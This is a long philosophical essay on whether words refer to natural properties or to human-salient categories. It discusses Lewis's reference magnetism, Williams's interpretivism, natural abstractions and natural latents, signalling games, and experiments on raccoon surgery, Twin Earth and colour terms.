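Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, argue that Lewis did believe in reference magnets for words. They say his theory of convention explained only when whole sentences are true, and that he admitted he had no account of what single words refer to, which they think magnets provide. Convention determines the truth conditions of sentences, and the words then refer to whatever makes the ideal theory true, given those conditions. They also cite Lewis's letters, including one from 2001 in which he wrote that fairly determinate thought or language requires reference magnetism.

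Schwarz replies in *Lewis on magnetism* that one could coherently use naturalness to choose between word meanings that give sentences the same truth conditions, but that this isn't what Lewis defended against Putnam. To answer Putnam's claim that an ideal theory can't be false, naturalness has to make some sentences false that would otherwise have been true. It can't do that if convention has already settled when every sentence is true. Lewis could have written the letters while believing that naturalness affects words only through thoughts.

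Schwarz admits that one of Lewis's footnotes counts against him. Countless lumps of matter near any cat, each differing from the next by a few particles, seem to deserve the name "cat" equally. Lewis wrote in the footnote that some things are by nature more eligible than others to be "referents or objects of thought", and he cited *Putnam's Paradox* in support.

On balance, the published papers support Weatherson and Schwarz. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis said it would be better to start with people's attitudes and then move to language, and that he was discussing language only because Putnam had. The letters show that he thought magnets were necessary, but they don't show that he thought magnets act on words directly.

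### Making the thinker rational

Williams has since developed his own theory in which naturalness affects words through thoughts. Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, summarises his book of the same name from the year before. He starts with perception and action. The shape of the metal strip in a thermostat represents the room's temperature because the strip bends as the room warms or cools, and its job is to do so. Williams thinks that human perceptual states represent things in roughly this way. Beliefs need a different account, because people can believe something false while every part of them is working properly. On his theory, the correct interpretation of a person's beliefs and desires is the one that makes the person most rational, given what they perceive and do. Words then get their meanings from thoughts by convention.

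Being rational here means responding well to reasons as well as acting consistently. If we interpret Mary as wanting a saucer of mud, her order is consistent with her beliefs, but she doesn't come out as very reasonable.

Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, explains that natural properties are magnets for human thoughts because of how humans reason. People form general beliefs by looking for good explanations of what they observe, and scrambled properties don't explain anything. An interpreter who assigned scrambled properties to someone's concepts would treat that person as bad at explaining things, even if the scrambling cancelled out and every thought kept its truth conditions.

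Pautz (2021) points out that this covers only concepts that people use in explanations, and "plus" and "game" don't seem to be among them. It is unclear why interpreting someone as rational would exclude a variant of addition that differs only for numbers far too large for them to compute. Williams answers that one could start from the idea that two groups have the same number of members when their members pair off one to one, and use logic to define all of arithmetic from there. He has no such account for "game", and thinks an interpreter should expect patterns for some kinds of concept but not a recipe for each one.

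Williams describes a different problem, raised by Imogen Dickie. Sally sees red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do this. But a demon with a tennis racquet is hitting them on a whim, so their colour explains nothing. Redness then explains what happens no better than a scrambled counterpart would, and Williams seems to lose his reason for interpreting Sally as thinking about redness. He replies that her explanation is good although it is false. It is simple, it predicts what she has seen, and it uses a property that explains things in normal circumstances.

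This reply also applies to the railing. A person who feels the cold metal and concludes that it has a lower temperature may be reasoning well from misleading evidence, and someone who concludes only that it feels colder is reasoning well too. An interpreter therefore can't choose between the two readings just by assuming that the speaker is rational, and would need to know more about how the speaker reasons, such as what they would say about the thermometer.

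### Critics of the theory

Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, doubts that an interpreter should assume people are rational in this broad sense. We can easily imagine people with no morals and, with a little more effort, people who don't learn from experience. It is much harder to imagine someone who fails at even the simplest deductions. Chalmers concludes that deduction and choosing means to ends matter much more to what someone thinks than induction and morality do. If he is right that induction plays no part, Williams loses his explanation of why people mean *green* rather than *grue*, since someone who expected unobserved emeralds to be blue could still be excellent at deduction.

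Chalmers also thinks that perception can do more to rule out scrambled interpretations. If people can see that two things are a metre apart, they can think about things too far away to see by adding up distances, and those thoughts can no longer be given scrambled interpretations. Williams replies that the scrambling can start in perception itself. Whenever one thing is a metre from another, their scrambled counterparts stand in the scrambled counterpart of that relation. A perceptual state whose function is to respond to the first fact therefore also has the function of responding to the second.

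Chalmers prefers to say that a concept stands for whatever makes certain key inferences involving it valid. For *cat*, these would include the inferences a person makes in counting objects as cats and in drawing conclusions from something's being a cat. This view is close to his informed-judgement test. Williams objects that nobody has a general way to identify the key inferences, and he doubts that most human concepts are so neatly structured.

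Pautz questions whether thoughts always come before words. He doesn't think that a normal human without language could believe that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth. Even if some mechanism in someone's brain made them scratch their head whenever exactly that many grains of sand were in front of them, they would have no idea how many there were. If some thoughts get their content from public language, an interpreter needs a way to rank the meanings of its words directly. Williams denies that such thoughts require language. A creature without words could watch sheep enter a pen, remember each one, and close the gate after the eleventh, and a creature with a vastly better memory could do the same with millions.

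### Minds built differently

Williams's explanation of reference magnets depends on facts about human beings, including how they reason and what counts as a good reason for them. He thinks one could make similar predictions about an alien mind only with an account of the alien's psychology and of what is rational for it, or with a theory of rationality that makes no assumptions about the thinker. Nobody has either, so the theory does not yet give an interpreter any basis for expecting aliens to mean natural properties.

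Williams's original theory required each of a thinker's beliefs to correspond to a separate inner state. Pautz showed that this causes trouble even with creatures much like us. He imagines an early human whose brain is a network with no such separate states, but who sees a tomato and reaches for it just as other people would. That person surely believes that something red and round is there.

Williams accepted that his account needed revising. He now gives each thinker x its own set of possible interpretations, Sₓ, suited to the way x's mind works. For a mind that thinks in something like sentences, they assign meanings to the word-like parts, and for a mind that thinks in something like maps, they work as one would read a map. An interpretation J in Sₓ is correct if and only if

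no other interpretation in Sₓ makes x as rational as J does, given x's evidence and dispositions to act.

Williams doesn't want to assume that octopuses, aliens, groups of people or future general AI think in sentences, and the revision leaves room for them. But an interpreter can't use it to work out what any of them mean without first knowing what belongs in Sₓ and what is rational for x. An interpreter of another kind would need the same information about us, including what is reasonable for someone who knows a railing's temperature only by touch.

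## The view that the two rankings largely agree

If people mostly noticed the divisions that really exist in the world, an interpreter whose mind worked differently from ours would have much less to find out about us. It could look for those divisions itself and expect our words to match them. Some philosophers and AI researchers think human categories do roughly match them, either because evolution fitted our categories to the world or because any mind that learns would need similar ones. If so, naturalness and salience usually favour the same meaning, and it seldom matters which one an interpreter uses.

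### Quine on the sense of similarity

Quine argued in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that people are born with a sense of which things are alike, and that nobody could learn anything without one. For example, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle, so it must already treat the ellipse as more like the circle.

Quine then asked why this inborn sense groups things in ways that lead us to correct predictions. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he answered that natural selection presumably produced this sense, so far as it fits the regularities of nature. For example, an animal that judged berries by the bush they grew on would have eaten better than one that judged them by the shape of the nearest stone.

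This explanation covers only groupings that affected our ancestors' survival, and distinctions between quark flavours did not. It also doesn't rule out cheggs. Someone born expecting chairs to give way to eggs in the year 3000 would so far have made the same successful predictions as everyone else, so selection could not have removed that expectation.

Quine also gave colour as an exception. Khalidi, in *Naturalizing Kinds*, quotes his remark that "Color is king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles." Colour helped our ancestors tell safe food from poisonous, but red things have little else in common. Quine thought people overcame their reliance on colour by trial and error, as scientists regrouped things in ways that gave better predictions. Chemists compare substances by their molecules, and biologists compare organisms by their ancestry or genes. So on his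 account the two rankings start out in rough agreement, and science then brings ours closer to the one in nature.

It is less clear whether the meanings of everyday words change too. Khalidi notes that Quine sometimes suggests everyday groupings will disappear, but elsewhere says scientific ones don't entirely replace them. Khalidi proposes that scientific categories replace everyday ones when the two serve roughly the same purpose. If healers group diseases by what they take to be the causes, medical researchers who find the real causes will probably change the groups. But someone choosing paint has no reason to give up "red" just because physicists don't need it.

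John Stuart Mill came close to merging the two rankings in 1843. He wrote that natural groups rest on the attributes that would most "impress the attention of a spectator who knew all their properties" and had no special interest in any of them. This is a kind of salience, but for an ideal observer. Mill contrasted such groups with Linnaeus's classification of plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers. Anyone can count stamens, but plants with the same number have little else in common. Khalidi thinks Mill should have left out the spectator and asked which properties help scientists predict and explain things. Mill's account is hard to apply to interpretation because actual speakers know only a few of a thing's properties and are often especially interested in one.

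### Why a learner needs simple categories

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, presents another argument for agreement in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, and this one does not rely on evolution. Suppose someone wants to learn which days are good for tennis. They describe each day by its sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), its air (warm or cold), its humidity (normal or high) and its wind (strong or weak). This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of day. Any set of these could be the good days, so there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible categories.

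A learner who took all of these categories equally seriously could never predict anything, because for every category that fits the days so far and includes some new kind of day, another fits equally well and excludes it. If the learner considers only rules that specify some features and ignore the rest, such as "warm and humid", there are 109 possibilities, counting the rule that no day is good. Seven days are then enough to find the right rule, provided each day eliminates half of those remaining. With forty features that have two possible values each, there would be over a trillion kinds of thing, and the number of possible categories would be 2 to the power of that number. Yudkowsky concludes that learning depends almost entirely on what the learner rules out beforehand.

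Yudkowsky therefore advises drawing simple boundaries around the places where things cluster. These are the clusters Rosch meant when she said that features come in bundles. But this method, like category utility, depends on the list of features, and a learner whose list contained "warm before the year 3000 or cold after it" would find different rules simple. Yudkowsky also concedes that nobody can tell where things cluster without already having divided them up a little. His argument shows that every learner needs some ranking, but not that all learners need the same one.

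People also coin words for reasons unrelated to clusters. In the comments on *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, one reader imagines collecting vanadium and using "Sparg" for any rock that contains vanadium and is small enough to carry. A rock's size is unrelated to its vanadium content, so Spargs are not a cluster, but the word is convenient. A reply points out that someone watching the collector would also find the word useful, because the rocks the collector brings back to base are nearly all Spargs.

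This reply supports the case for agreement more than it may seem to. People are part of the world, so a category that exists for human convenience often marks a real pattern in how people behave. An interpreter could find the pattern by watching the collector, though not by studying rocks.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In 2021 John Wentworth, who works on making AI systems do what people want, proposed a bolder version of the view. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the concepts people use. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides this into three claims: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information about the system that matters far away from it; these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language; and a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries.

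A gear, for example, contains a vast number of jiggling atoms, but someone who wants to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do needs only the gear's angle. Wentworth thinks chaos is a major reason such short summaries exist. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, the slightest uncertainty about their positions and speeds grows until nobody can predict where they are. Only quantities that don't change, such as the number of balls and their total energy, remain predictable.

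This ranking is objective but differs from Lewis's. The angle of a gear would have a very long definition in terms of quarks, so Lewis would count it as unnatural. In Wentworth's scheme it ranks high because it carries so much of the information that matters elsewhere. A large-scale category such as "shoe" can therefore rank high even if no one has defined it in terms of physics.

Wentworth's second claim is that the two rankings agree. He regarded this as mainly an empirical hypothesis, which nobody yet had the tools to test. He planned to simulate physical systems in detail, calculate which information survives at a distance, and see whether people recognised the results as familiar concepts.

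Even if the world has short summaries, it may have several equally good ones. A reader commenting on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* makes this objection, citing competing schools of scientists who explain the same phenomenon in different terms. If so, an interpreter might have excellent concepts that don't match ours.

### Variables that any good model contains

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem that partly answers this objection. In the theorem, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them using different *latent variables*, which are unobserved quantities that a model uses to explain observations. Whatever variable Bob uses, Alice can be sure that he could work out the value of her variable, Λ, from the value of his if Λ meets two conditions.

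One condition is that Λ accounts for the whole connection between the two observations:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Once Alice knows Λ, learning X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂. The other condition is that each observation is enough to recover Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. If there are more than two observations, any one of them has to be enough, so Λ is still recoverable when some are missing. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*.

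For example, suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Alice draws a coin and tosses it 25 times in the morning and 25 times in the afternoon. Her latent variable is the kind of coin. Given the kind, the morning's tosses provide no information about the afternoon's, so the first condition holds. The second very nearly holds, because the majority result in a batch of 25 tosses indicates the wrong kind of coin only about once in 2,700 batches.

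How one divides up the observations matters. A single toss is misleading one time in five, so the second condition would fail badly if each of the 50 tosses counted as a separate observation. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about 1,000 rolls of a biased die. Any 999 of the rolls give about the same estimate of the bias, but the theorem gives a much better guarantee if one treats the rolls as two batches of 500.

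### Why the variable translates

Bob has never thought about kinds of coin. He explains the tosses by some variable of his own, such as the settings of the machine that stamped the coin. The theorem requires his variable, too, to account for the whole connection between the two batches.

Suppose for simplicity that the majority is never misleading. Take any value of Bob's variable, and let p be the probability, given that value, of mostly heads in the morning. The two batches always have the same majority, so p is also the probability of mostly heads in the afternoon. Since the batches are independent given Bob's variable, the probability of mostly heads in the morning and mostly tails in the afternoon is

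p × (1 − p).

But this never happens, and Bob knows it because he makes the same predictions as Alice. So p(1 − p) = 0, which means p is 0 or 1. Every value of Bob's variable therefore determines which kind of coin it is. He can translate Alice's term for a coin that favours heads, even though he didn't have that concept before.

When the majority is occasionally misleading, the conclusion is only approximately true. In this example, the two majorities differ about once in 1,350 draws. If a value of Bob's variable left each batch with a 50% chance of being mostly heads, the majorities would differ in half the draws where that value occurred. Such values can therefore occur in at most about 0.15% of draws.

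Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same again. Seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Alice and Bob can estimate the bias from 1,000 tosses only to within about 0.03, so they can share only an approximate figure.

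They also prove that no weaker conditions would give Alice her guarantee. Bob could use the full record of the morning's tosses as his latent variable. Given that record, the morning's tosses are already known, so the two batches are trivially independent. For Alice's variable to be recoverable even from this one, the morning's tosses must be enough to determine it. By the same argument, the afternoon's tosses must also be enough.

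### What the theorem leaves open

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent. In a container of gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk is enough to estimate the temperature, and chunks that are far enough apart are almost independent once the temperature is known. This may seem to favour *lower in temperature* as the meaning of "colder". If one observation comes from the railing and the other from the bench, temperature is what they have in common.

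But if both come from the railing, each reveals that the railing is metal and how warm it is. The variable they share then includes the material, and how cold something feels depends on both its material and its temperature. An interpreter who knows a little about how hands sense cold can therefore express either reading, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the speaker meant. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who want to communicate must still do the hard work of matching words to variables.

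The theorem doesn't exclude scrambled meanings either. If a variable is a natural latent, so is any one-to-one recoding of it, because anyone who knows one can work out the other. A temperature scale that swaps 10 degrees with 30 contains the same information as the ordinary scale. Yet a word for temperatures between 25 and 35 on the ordinary scale would, on the other, cover 10 and everything between 25 and 35 except 30. Favouring the ordinary scale requires a further condition, such as Gärdenfors's requirement that natural properties be convex.

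The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is also demanding. Someone who expects emeralds to be blue after time t doesn't share our predictions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them and can't explain why "green" doesn't mean *grue*. Newton's "mass" is a less exotic case. His predictions agree almost perfectly with Einstein's at everyday speeds, where it hardly matters whether he meant rest mass or relativistic mass. At speeds high enough for the difference to matter, his predictions are wrong and the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. The same problem will often arise when an interpreter has better science than the speaker.

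In addition, many pairs of observations have no natural latent. A mother's height helps to predict her daughter's, but nothing that can be determined from either height alone explains the connection. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a looser, partly random kind of variable, which gave less satisfying guarantees. They believed they had proved that whenever a looser variable approximately exists, a stricter one does too, but the updated online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in the proof and describes the problem as still open.

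### Words that follow payoffs

In *Games and Kinds*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2016) doubts that words need to track clusters of properties. She argues that words function to help people act successfully, so we shouldn't expect them to follow the clusters when success depends on something else.

Her models are signalling games, developed from one David Lewis devised in 1969 to explain how signals get their meanings. They work like Jäger and van Rooij's game with points on a disc, except that the sender sees a state of the world and the receiver responds to the signal with an act. The further the act is from the ideal one, the less both players earn. In *Evolving Perceptual Categories*, O'Connor describes what happens when strategies that earn more become more common in a population. Gerhard Jäger showed that the outcomes to which a population returns after a small disturbance are those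 in which the sender gives each state the signal whose act suits it best. Elliott Wagner later found that other outcomes can sometimes persist, though this is less likely with many states.

Neighbouring states therefore end up with the same signal. This seems to support the view that our categories follow real similarity, but O'Connor points out that distances in the model represent only payoffs. If the same acts work equally well in two states, they sit at the same point in the model, however different they really are.

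In an invented example, the state of a game is an edible mushroom, a deadly mushroom, an apple or a wasps' nest, each equally likely. The receiver can eat it or leave it alone, and both players earn 1 if that choice is right and 0 otherwise. They have two signals. If one signal covers the mushrooms and the other covers the apple and the nest, any response to either signal is right only half the time, so the players average 0.5. They average 1 if one signal covers the edible mushroom and the apple and the other covers the deadly mushroom and the nest. This second arrangement will spread, even though a mycologist would group the two mushrooms together.

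Some researchers draw a much stronger conclusion from models like this. The psychologist Donald Hoffman holds that evolution rewards fitness rather than accuracy, so we have no reason to think that our perceptual categories match the world. O'Connor replies that this follows only if payoffs depend little on how the world is, and usually they depend on it heavily. For example, a vervet monkey should respond the same way to a leopard 20 feet away as to one 21 feet away, because the two situations are physically so alike.

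The agreement is less reliable for very different things than for very similar ones. Very similar things usually call for the same response, so they tend to share a category, but very different things can call for the same response too. If one escape route works against both leopards and human hunters, a vervet needs only one category for them. Similarly, surfaces that reflect light in nearly identical ways look alike, but surfaces that reflect it quite differently sometimes do too. An interpreter can therefore be fairly confident that "red" applies to anything almost identical to a red thing, but shouldn't assume that red things share some physical property that other things lack.

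O'Connor describes a second way words can fail to match divisions in the world. A set of terms may respect the structure of properties and still be partly conventional. If lengths vary smoothly and a language has two words for them, the lengths themselves need not determine where the boundary between "short" and "long" falls.

These results depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses, so they show what could happen rather than how often it does. O'Connor grants that her central point about perception does not require game theory, since evolution obviously responds to success. The models are useful mainly because they separate similarity from payoffs, which informal arguments tend to conflate. She adds that someone who thinks natural kinds are clusters of properties can respond by adopting *promiscuous realism*, the view that the world contains many real groupings and that different purposes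 call for different ones. But an interpreter would then need to know the speaker's purposes to choose between the groupings.

### Categories with many uses

The mushroom game has only one task. If the players also had to decide where to look for things, and both kinds of mushroom grew in damp woods, a word for mushrooms would be useful. A listener who heard it would know where to search, though not what is safe to eat. With two more signals, the players could give each thing its own name and do both tasks well. But they couldn't name everything in a world with thousands of kinds of thing, and a category whose members are alike in many ways would help with more of their tasks than one whose members are alike in only a few.

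Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, defines natural kinds roughly as the categories that best serve us, with our aims and abilities, and would also best serve a wide range of other agents with different ones. She regards this standard as ultimately subjective, since it depends on what agents want. But the resulting kinds are fairly objective, because changing one agent's wants has little effect on which categories qualify.

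If this is right, the two rankings should agree best on categories that people use for many unrelated purposes. *Water* is probably one. People drink it, wash in it, sail on it and put out fires with it, and a creature that did none of these things might still need to predict where water flows and when it freezes. *Weed* is at the other extreme. Gardeners call a plant a weed when they don't want it where it is, and an interpreter can't find out what they want by studying the plant.

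## Whether words follow appearance or hidden structure

The two rankings should agree on the word *water*, because the clear liquid that people drink and wash in is nearly always H2O. This makes everyday talk about water poor evidence of which ranking speakers follow, so psychologists have asked people about things that look like one kind but have the internal structure of another.

### Surgery on a raccoon

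Frank Keil published the best-known experiments of this type in 1989. JoVE's *categories and inductive inferences* describes one of his stories, in which a raccoon was altered step by step until it was black with a white stripe and had implanted glands that made it smell like a skunk. Keil then asked children whether it was a raccoon or a skunk. In a similar story, a tyre was made into a shoe.

An answer scored 1 if the child thought the thing had changed kind, 2 if the child was unsure, and 3 if the child thought it had stayed the same kind. Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, estimated Keil's averages from his graphs and repeated the study with 45 people. The table shows both sets of results. Asplin's figures are for first answers about familiar animals and plants, and the last column shows answers about what kind of young or seedlings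 the altered thing would have.

| Group | Animals and plants | Artefacts | Offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keil, about 5½ years | 1.75 | 1.4 | |
| Keil, about 7½ years | 2.5 | 1.2 | |
| Keil, nearly 10 years | 2.8 | 1.3 | |
| Asplin, 7 years | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.48 |
| Asplin, 10 years | 1.35 | 1.02 | 1.73 |
| Asplin, adults | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.27 |

In both studies, older participants treated animals and artefacts differently. A tyre made into a shoe is a shoe, but an animal that looks like a skunk may still be a raccoon. But Keil's ten-year-olds were nearly unanimous that the animal had stayed the same, while Asplin's adults were closer to saying that it had changed.

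Asplin attributes much of this to the interviews. Her interviewer followed a fixed script and didn't know what the study was meant to show. Keil's interviewers challenged the children's answers, and often told them what kind of parents the animal had and what kind of babies it would have. This may have led the children towards the expected answer. It may also have given them evidence they considered relevant, since a person who thinks ancestry makes an animal a raccoon would want to know about its parents. Asplin's scores are therefore a better guide than Keil's to what people say unprompted.

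The age at which children start to look past appearances also depends on the task. *To Be or Not to Be*, an article on how people classify foods and other things that have been altered, reports that in other experiments four-year-olds already gave more weight to an animal's insides than to its outward features.

Some of Asplin's stories were about things her participants had probably never heard of, such as the hoatzin, a rainforest bird that climbs trees with its wings. People answered these questions much as they answered the ones about horses and raccoons, so they can't have been relying on knowledge of a hoatzin's insides. They seem to have assumed that an animal of any species has something inside it that surgery on the surface doesn't change. Psychologists call this assumption *psychological essentialism*, the belief that members of a kind share an inner nature that makes them what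 they are, whether or not anyone knows what it is. People could hold this belief even if species have no essences.

These results count against a simple version of the view that human categories set the ranking, in which a word stands for things that look alike. They fit the view that nature sets the ranking, because ancestry and genes explain more about an animal than its stripes do. But the answers changed with age even though the raccoon was the same, which is easier to explain if speakers' own reasoning matters. Asplin also recorded people's reasons, and those who thought the animal was still a raccoon nearly always gave biological ones, such as that nothing inside it had changed. Someone who thinks nature alone sets the ranking could reply that seven-year-olds mean the same thing by "skunk" as adults do but are wrong about which animals are skunks. The experiment can't exclude this,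 because it measured how people apply words, not whether they apply them correctly.

Eight of Asplin's 45 participants, four of them adults, consistently said that the altered animal was now a skunk but would have raccoon babies. Asplin took them to be at an intermediate stage of understanding. They may instead have been using one standard to name the animal and another to predict its young.

### Tea and salt water

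Water has a hidden structure that most adults can name. If people think a liquid is water because it is H2O, they should call it "water" when they believe it contains enough H2O. Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, tested this by asking students how much H2O was in various liquids, only some of which people call "water". The four experiments involved 159 undergraduates in all. Neither the presence nor the proportion of H2O accounted well for which liquids are called "water". On average, the students thought that tea was 91% H2O and salt water only 83%, so no minimum percentage could include salt water and exclude tea.

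People may have another reason not to call tea "water". A host who offers a guest water and brings tea has misled the guest, even if tea is a kind of water, because a more informative word was available. Names may also reflect what matters to a drinker, as when people say "salt water" to warn that the water isn't fit to drink. So the results don't show that H2O is irrelevant to what "water" means, only that an interpreter who predicted people's use of the word from chemistry alone would often be wrong, even about something as ordinary as tea.

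Many philosophers have assumed that everyday kinds correspond to scientific ones. *Water is not H2O*, a philosophical paper with the same title as Malt's, points out that much depends on this assumption. Chemists can discover which liquids the everyday word "water" applies to if it stands for a chemical kind, but otherwise their discoveries about H2O may not settle the question.

### The liquid on Twin Earth

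In Hilary Putnam's most famous example, a distant planet called Twin Earth has a clear, drinkable liquid with all the familiar properties of water. It contains no H2O and has a different chemical composition, which Putnam calls XYZ. Most philosophers have thought it obvious that this liquid is not water. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) describes how arguments like this persuaded many of them that the causal history of the word "water" determines what it refers to, rather than the description in a speaker's mind.

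If the standard answer is right, it may also apply to the railing and the bench. In *Knowledge of Manifest Natural Kinds*, the philosopher Scott Soames groups "is hotter than" with "is water" and "is gold". We learn from science what these expressions stand for, so someone who called the railing colder than the bench would have been mistaken.

Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*, asked whether ordinary people share the philosophers' judgement. In an earlier study by Pamela Corcoran, people rated their agreement that the Twin Earth liquid was water, and their answers clustered at opposite ends of the scale. Tobia and colleagues suspected that many people wanted to say both, so they added a third option, that the liquid is water in one sense but is not water in another, when you think about what it really means to be water. They used Corcoran's wording for the stories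 so that they couldn't write them to suit their hypothesis.

Six hundred people recruited online each read one story about water, gold or tigers. In half the stories, the substance or animal on Twin Earth looked like the one on Earth but had a different inner structure. In the other half, it looked different as well. The table covers the 391 people who correctly answered two questions about what they had read.

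| Story | Is and isn't, in different senses | Simply is | Simply isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Looks like a tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Looks like water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Doesn't look like gold | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Doesn't look like a tiger | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Doesn't look like water | 15% | 4% | 81% |

Only a quarter of the people who read about the liquid that looked like water gave the philosophers' answer. But some people may have chosen the option to say both just because it sounded careful. In the lower half of the table, 15% to 25% chose it even for things that were unlike the real ones both inside and out, which gives an idea of how often this happened. Allowing for this leaves a difference of 49 percentage points for gold and 39 for water, but only 17 for tigers. Looking like the real thing reduced the odds of the answer "simply isn't" about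 sevenfold among people who had passed the comprehension questions, but only about threefold when Tobia and colleagues included those who had failed.

In another experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the statement separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For things that looked like the real ones, the average rating was 4.73 for being a member of the kind in a sense and 4.39 for ultimately not being one, both slightly above the midpoint of 4. A substantial number of people agreed with both halves, so the averages don't just reflect two groups who disagreed with each other.

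### Two meanings or one?

Someone could accept these results and still think that only hidden structure counts. "There's a sense in which it's water" may just mean that people could loosely call it water, as they call a plastic duck a duck. Tobia and colleagues reply with an earlier experiment about a mother who looks after her children only to impress other people. Participants agreed that in a sense she was clearly a mother, but that ultimately she wasn't one at all. Since they surely thought she was literally a mother, the phrase doesn't always signal loose talk, but it could still do so in the case of water.

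Appearance and structure might instead both count towards a single standard, which XYZ partly meets. A man who is five feet eleven is borderline tall, and people might say that he is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense, although "tall" has only one meaning. Tobia and colleagues suggest testing whether people do say this. If they do, the answers about Twin Earth are weaker evidence that "water" has two meanings.

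Tobia and colleagues lean towards the view that words like "water", "gold" and "tiger" each have two related meanings, one based on appearance and another based on what normally explains that appearance. Similarly, "book" can stand for a bound object or for the text printed in it, and "paper" and "composition" work in the same way.

This would complicate the test of asking well-informed speakers what they meant. The participants knew everything relevant about XYZ, and many of them still wouldn't settle on one verdict. A speaker who reacts to the thermometer by saying that the railing is colder in one sense and not in another has passed the test, but an interpreter can't tell from the answer which sense the original remark had. To find out, the interpreter has to look at what the speaker was doing at the time.

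### Swimming pools and salmon

To test whether the situation mattered, Tobia and colleagues gave 456 people the Twin Earth stories. Some versions included a university's rule that science students must be given water for their practical tests, and others included a town's rule that residents may not make pools of water at home without approval. People were more willing to agree that the liquid was water under the town's rule than under the university's, and the answers of those who read no rule fell in between. The stories about gold and tigers showed the same pattern. The situation had a small effect, accounting for only about 4% of the variation in answers.

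A more realistic story described salmon genetically modified to grow all year round. They looked and tasted like other salmon, but the laboratory reported that they belonged to a different scientific category. People were more willing to call them salmon when the story concerned a farmers' market than when it concerned laboratory tests. The result held for 150 people recruited online and for 193 graduate students, nearly all from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so ignorance or carelessness doesn't seem to explain it.

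These experiments have a weakness as evidence about meaning, because participants who read about the town's rule may have been thinking about what it ought to cover. Pools of XYZ are as dangerous as pools of water, which is a good reason to require approval for them whatever "water" means. Participants were asked whether the liquid was water, not whether the rule applied to it, but their view on the second question could easily have influenced their answer to the first. An interpreter who has to act on the rule, though, may only need to know which liquids people would expect it to cover.

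### Paints that match

Colour words follow appearance more clearly. Two paints can look the same yellow in daylight while reflecting quite different mixtures of wavelengths. This happens because the eye has three kinds of cone, the cells that respond to colour, and it can't distinguish two lights that have the same effect on each kind. People call both paints yellow, and learning about the wavelengths gives them no reason to stop.

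Here, as with "amulet" and gold, usage outweighs naturalness. "Yellow" doesn't stand for a simple physical property that only one of the paints has, and naturalness does little to settle where one colour word stops applying and the next starts. Quine's remark that colour matters little in the universe at large suggests the same.

Languages also put these boundaries in different places. In Berinmo, for example, one word covers most of what English speakers call green and blue, and another covers yellow together with parts of green and orange (Jraissati and Douven 2017, *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*). Even so, unrelated languages with the same number of basic colour words tend to divide colours similarly.

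Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal offered an explanation in 2007. They took the 330 colour samples that researchers had shown to speakers of 110 languages in the World Color Survey, and placed them in a similarity space. If d is the distance between two colours, their similarity is

sim = exp(−0.001 × d²),

which is about 0.90 for a distance of 10 and 0.08 for a distance of 50. A computer sorted the samples into categories at random, then moved them one at a time to whichever category most improved the well-formedness score, which rewards similarity within categories and difference between them. With three, four, five or six categories, the results closely resembled the vocabularies of real languages.

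This works because colour space, unlike Jäger and van Rooij's disc, is irregular. Yellow and red stick out because people can see more saturated versions of them than of blue and green, so rotating a good set of categories usually lowers its score. Learning experiments support the same conclusion. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, chains of people learned colour vocabularies from one another, starting with random ones. The final vocabularies matched those of real languages much better before the researchers rotated them to different hues than after.

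Jraissati and Douven found that the explanation fails for eleven categories, the number of basic colour words in English and French. The best-scoring set they found had no category for red. It divided what French speakers call "rouge" between orange and a dark purple, and had separate categories for cyan and teal, which French speakers count as green or blue. An interpreter who relied on this score would do well with a language with five colour words but badly with French.

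### Perception and need

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, replaced the score with a trade-off. A good vocabulary tells listeners a lot about the colour a speaker has in mind, without being too complex. If M is the meaning the speaker wants to convey, W the word and Y the colour, the best vocabulary is the one with the lowest value of

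I(M; W) − β × I(Y; W).

Here I(M; W) is how much information the word carries about the speaker's meaning, which measures complexity, and I(Y; W) is how much information it gives the listener about the colour, which measures accuracy. The number β is the weight given to accuracy.

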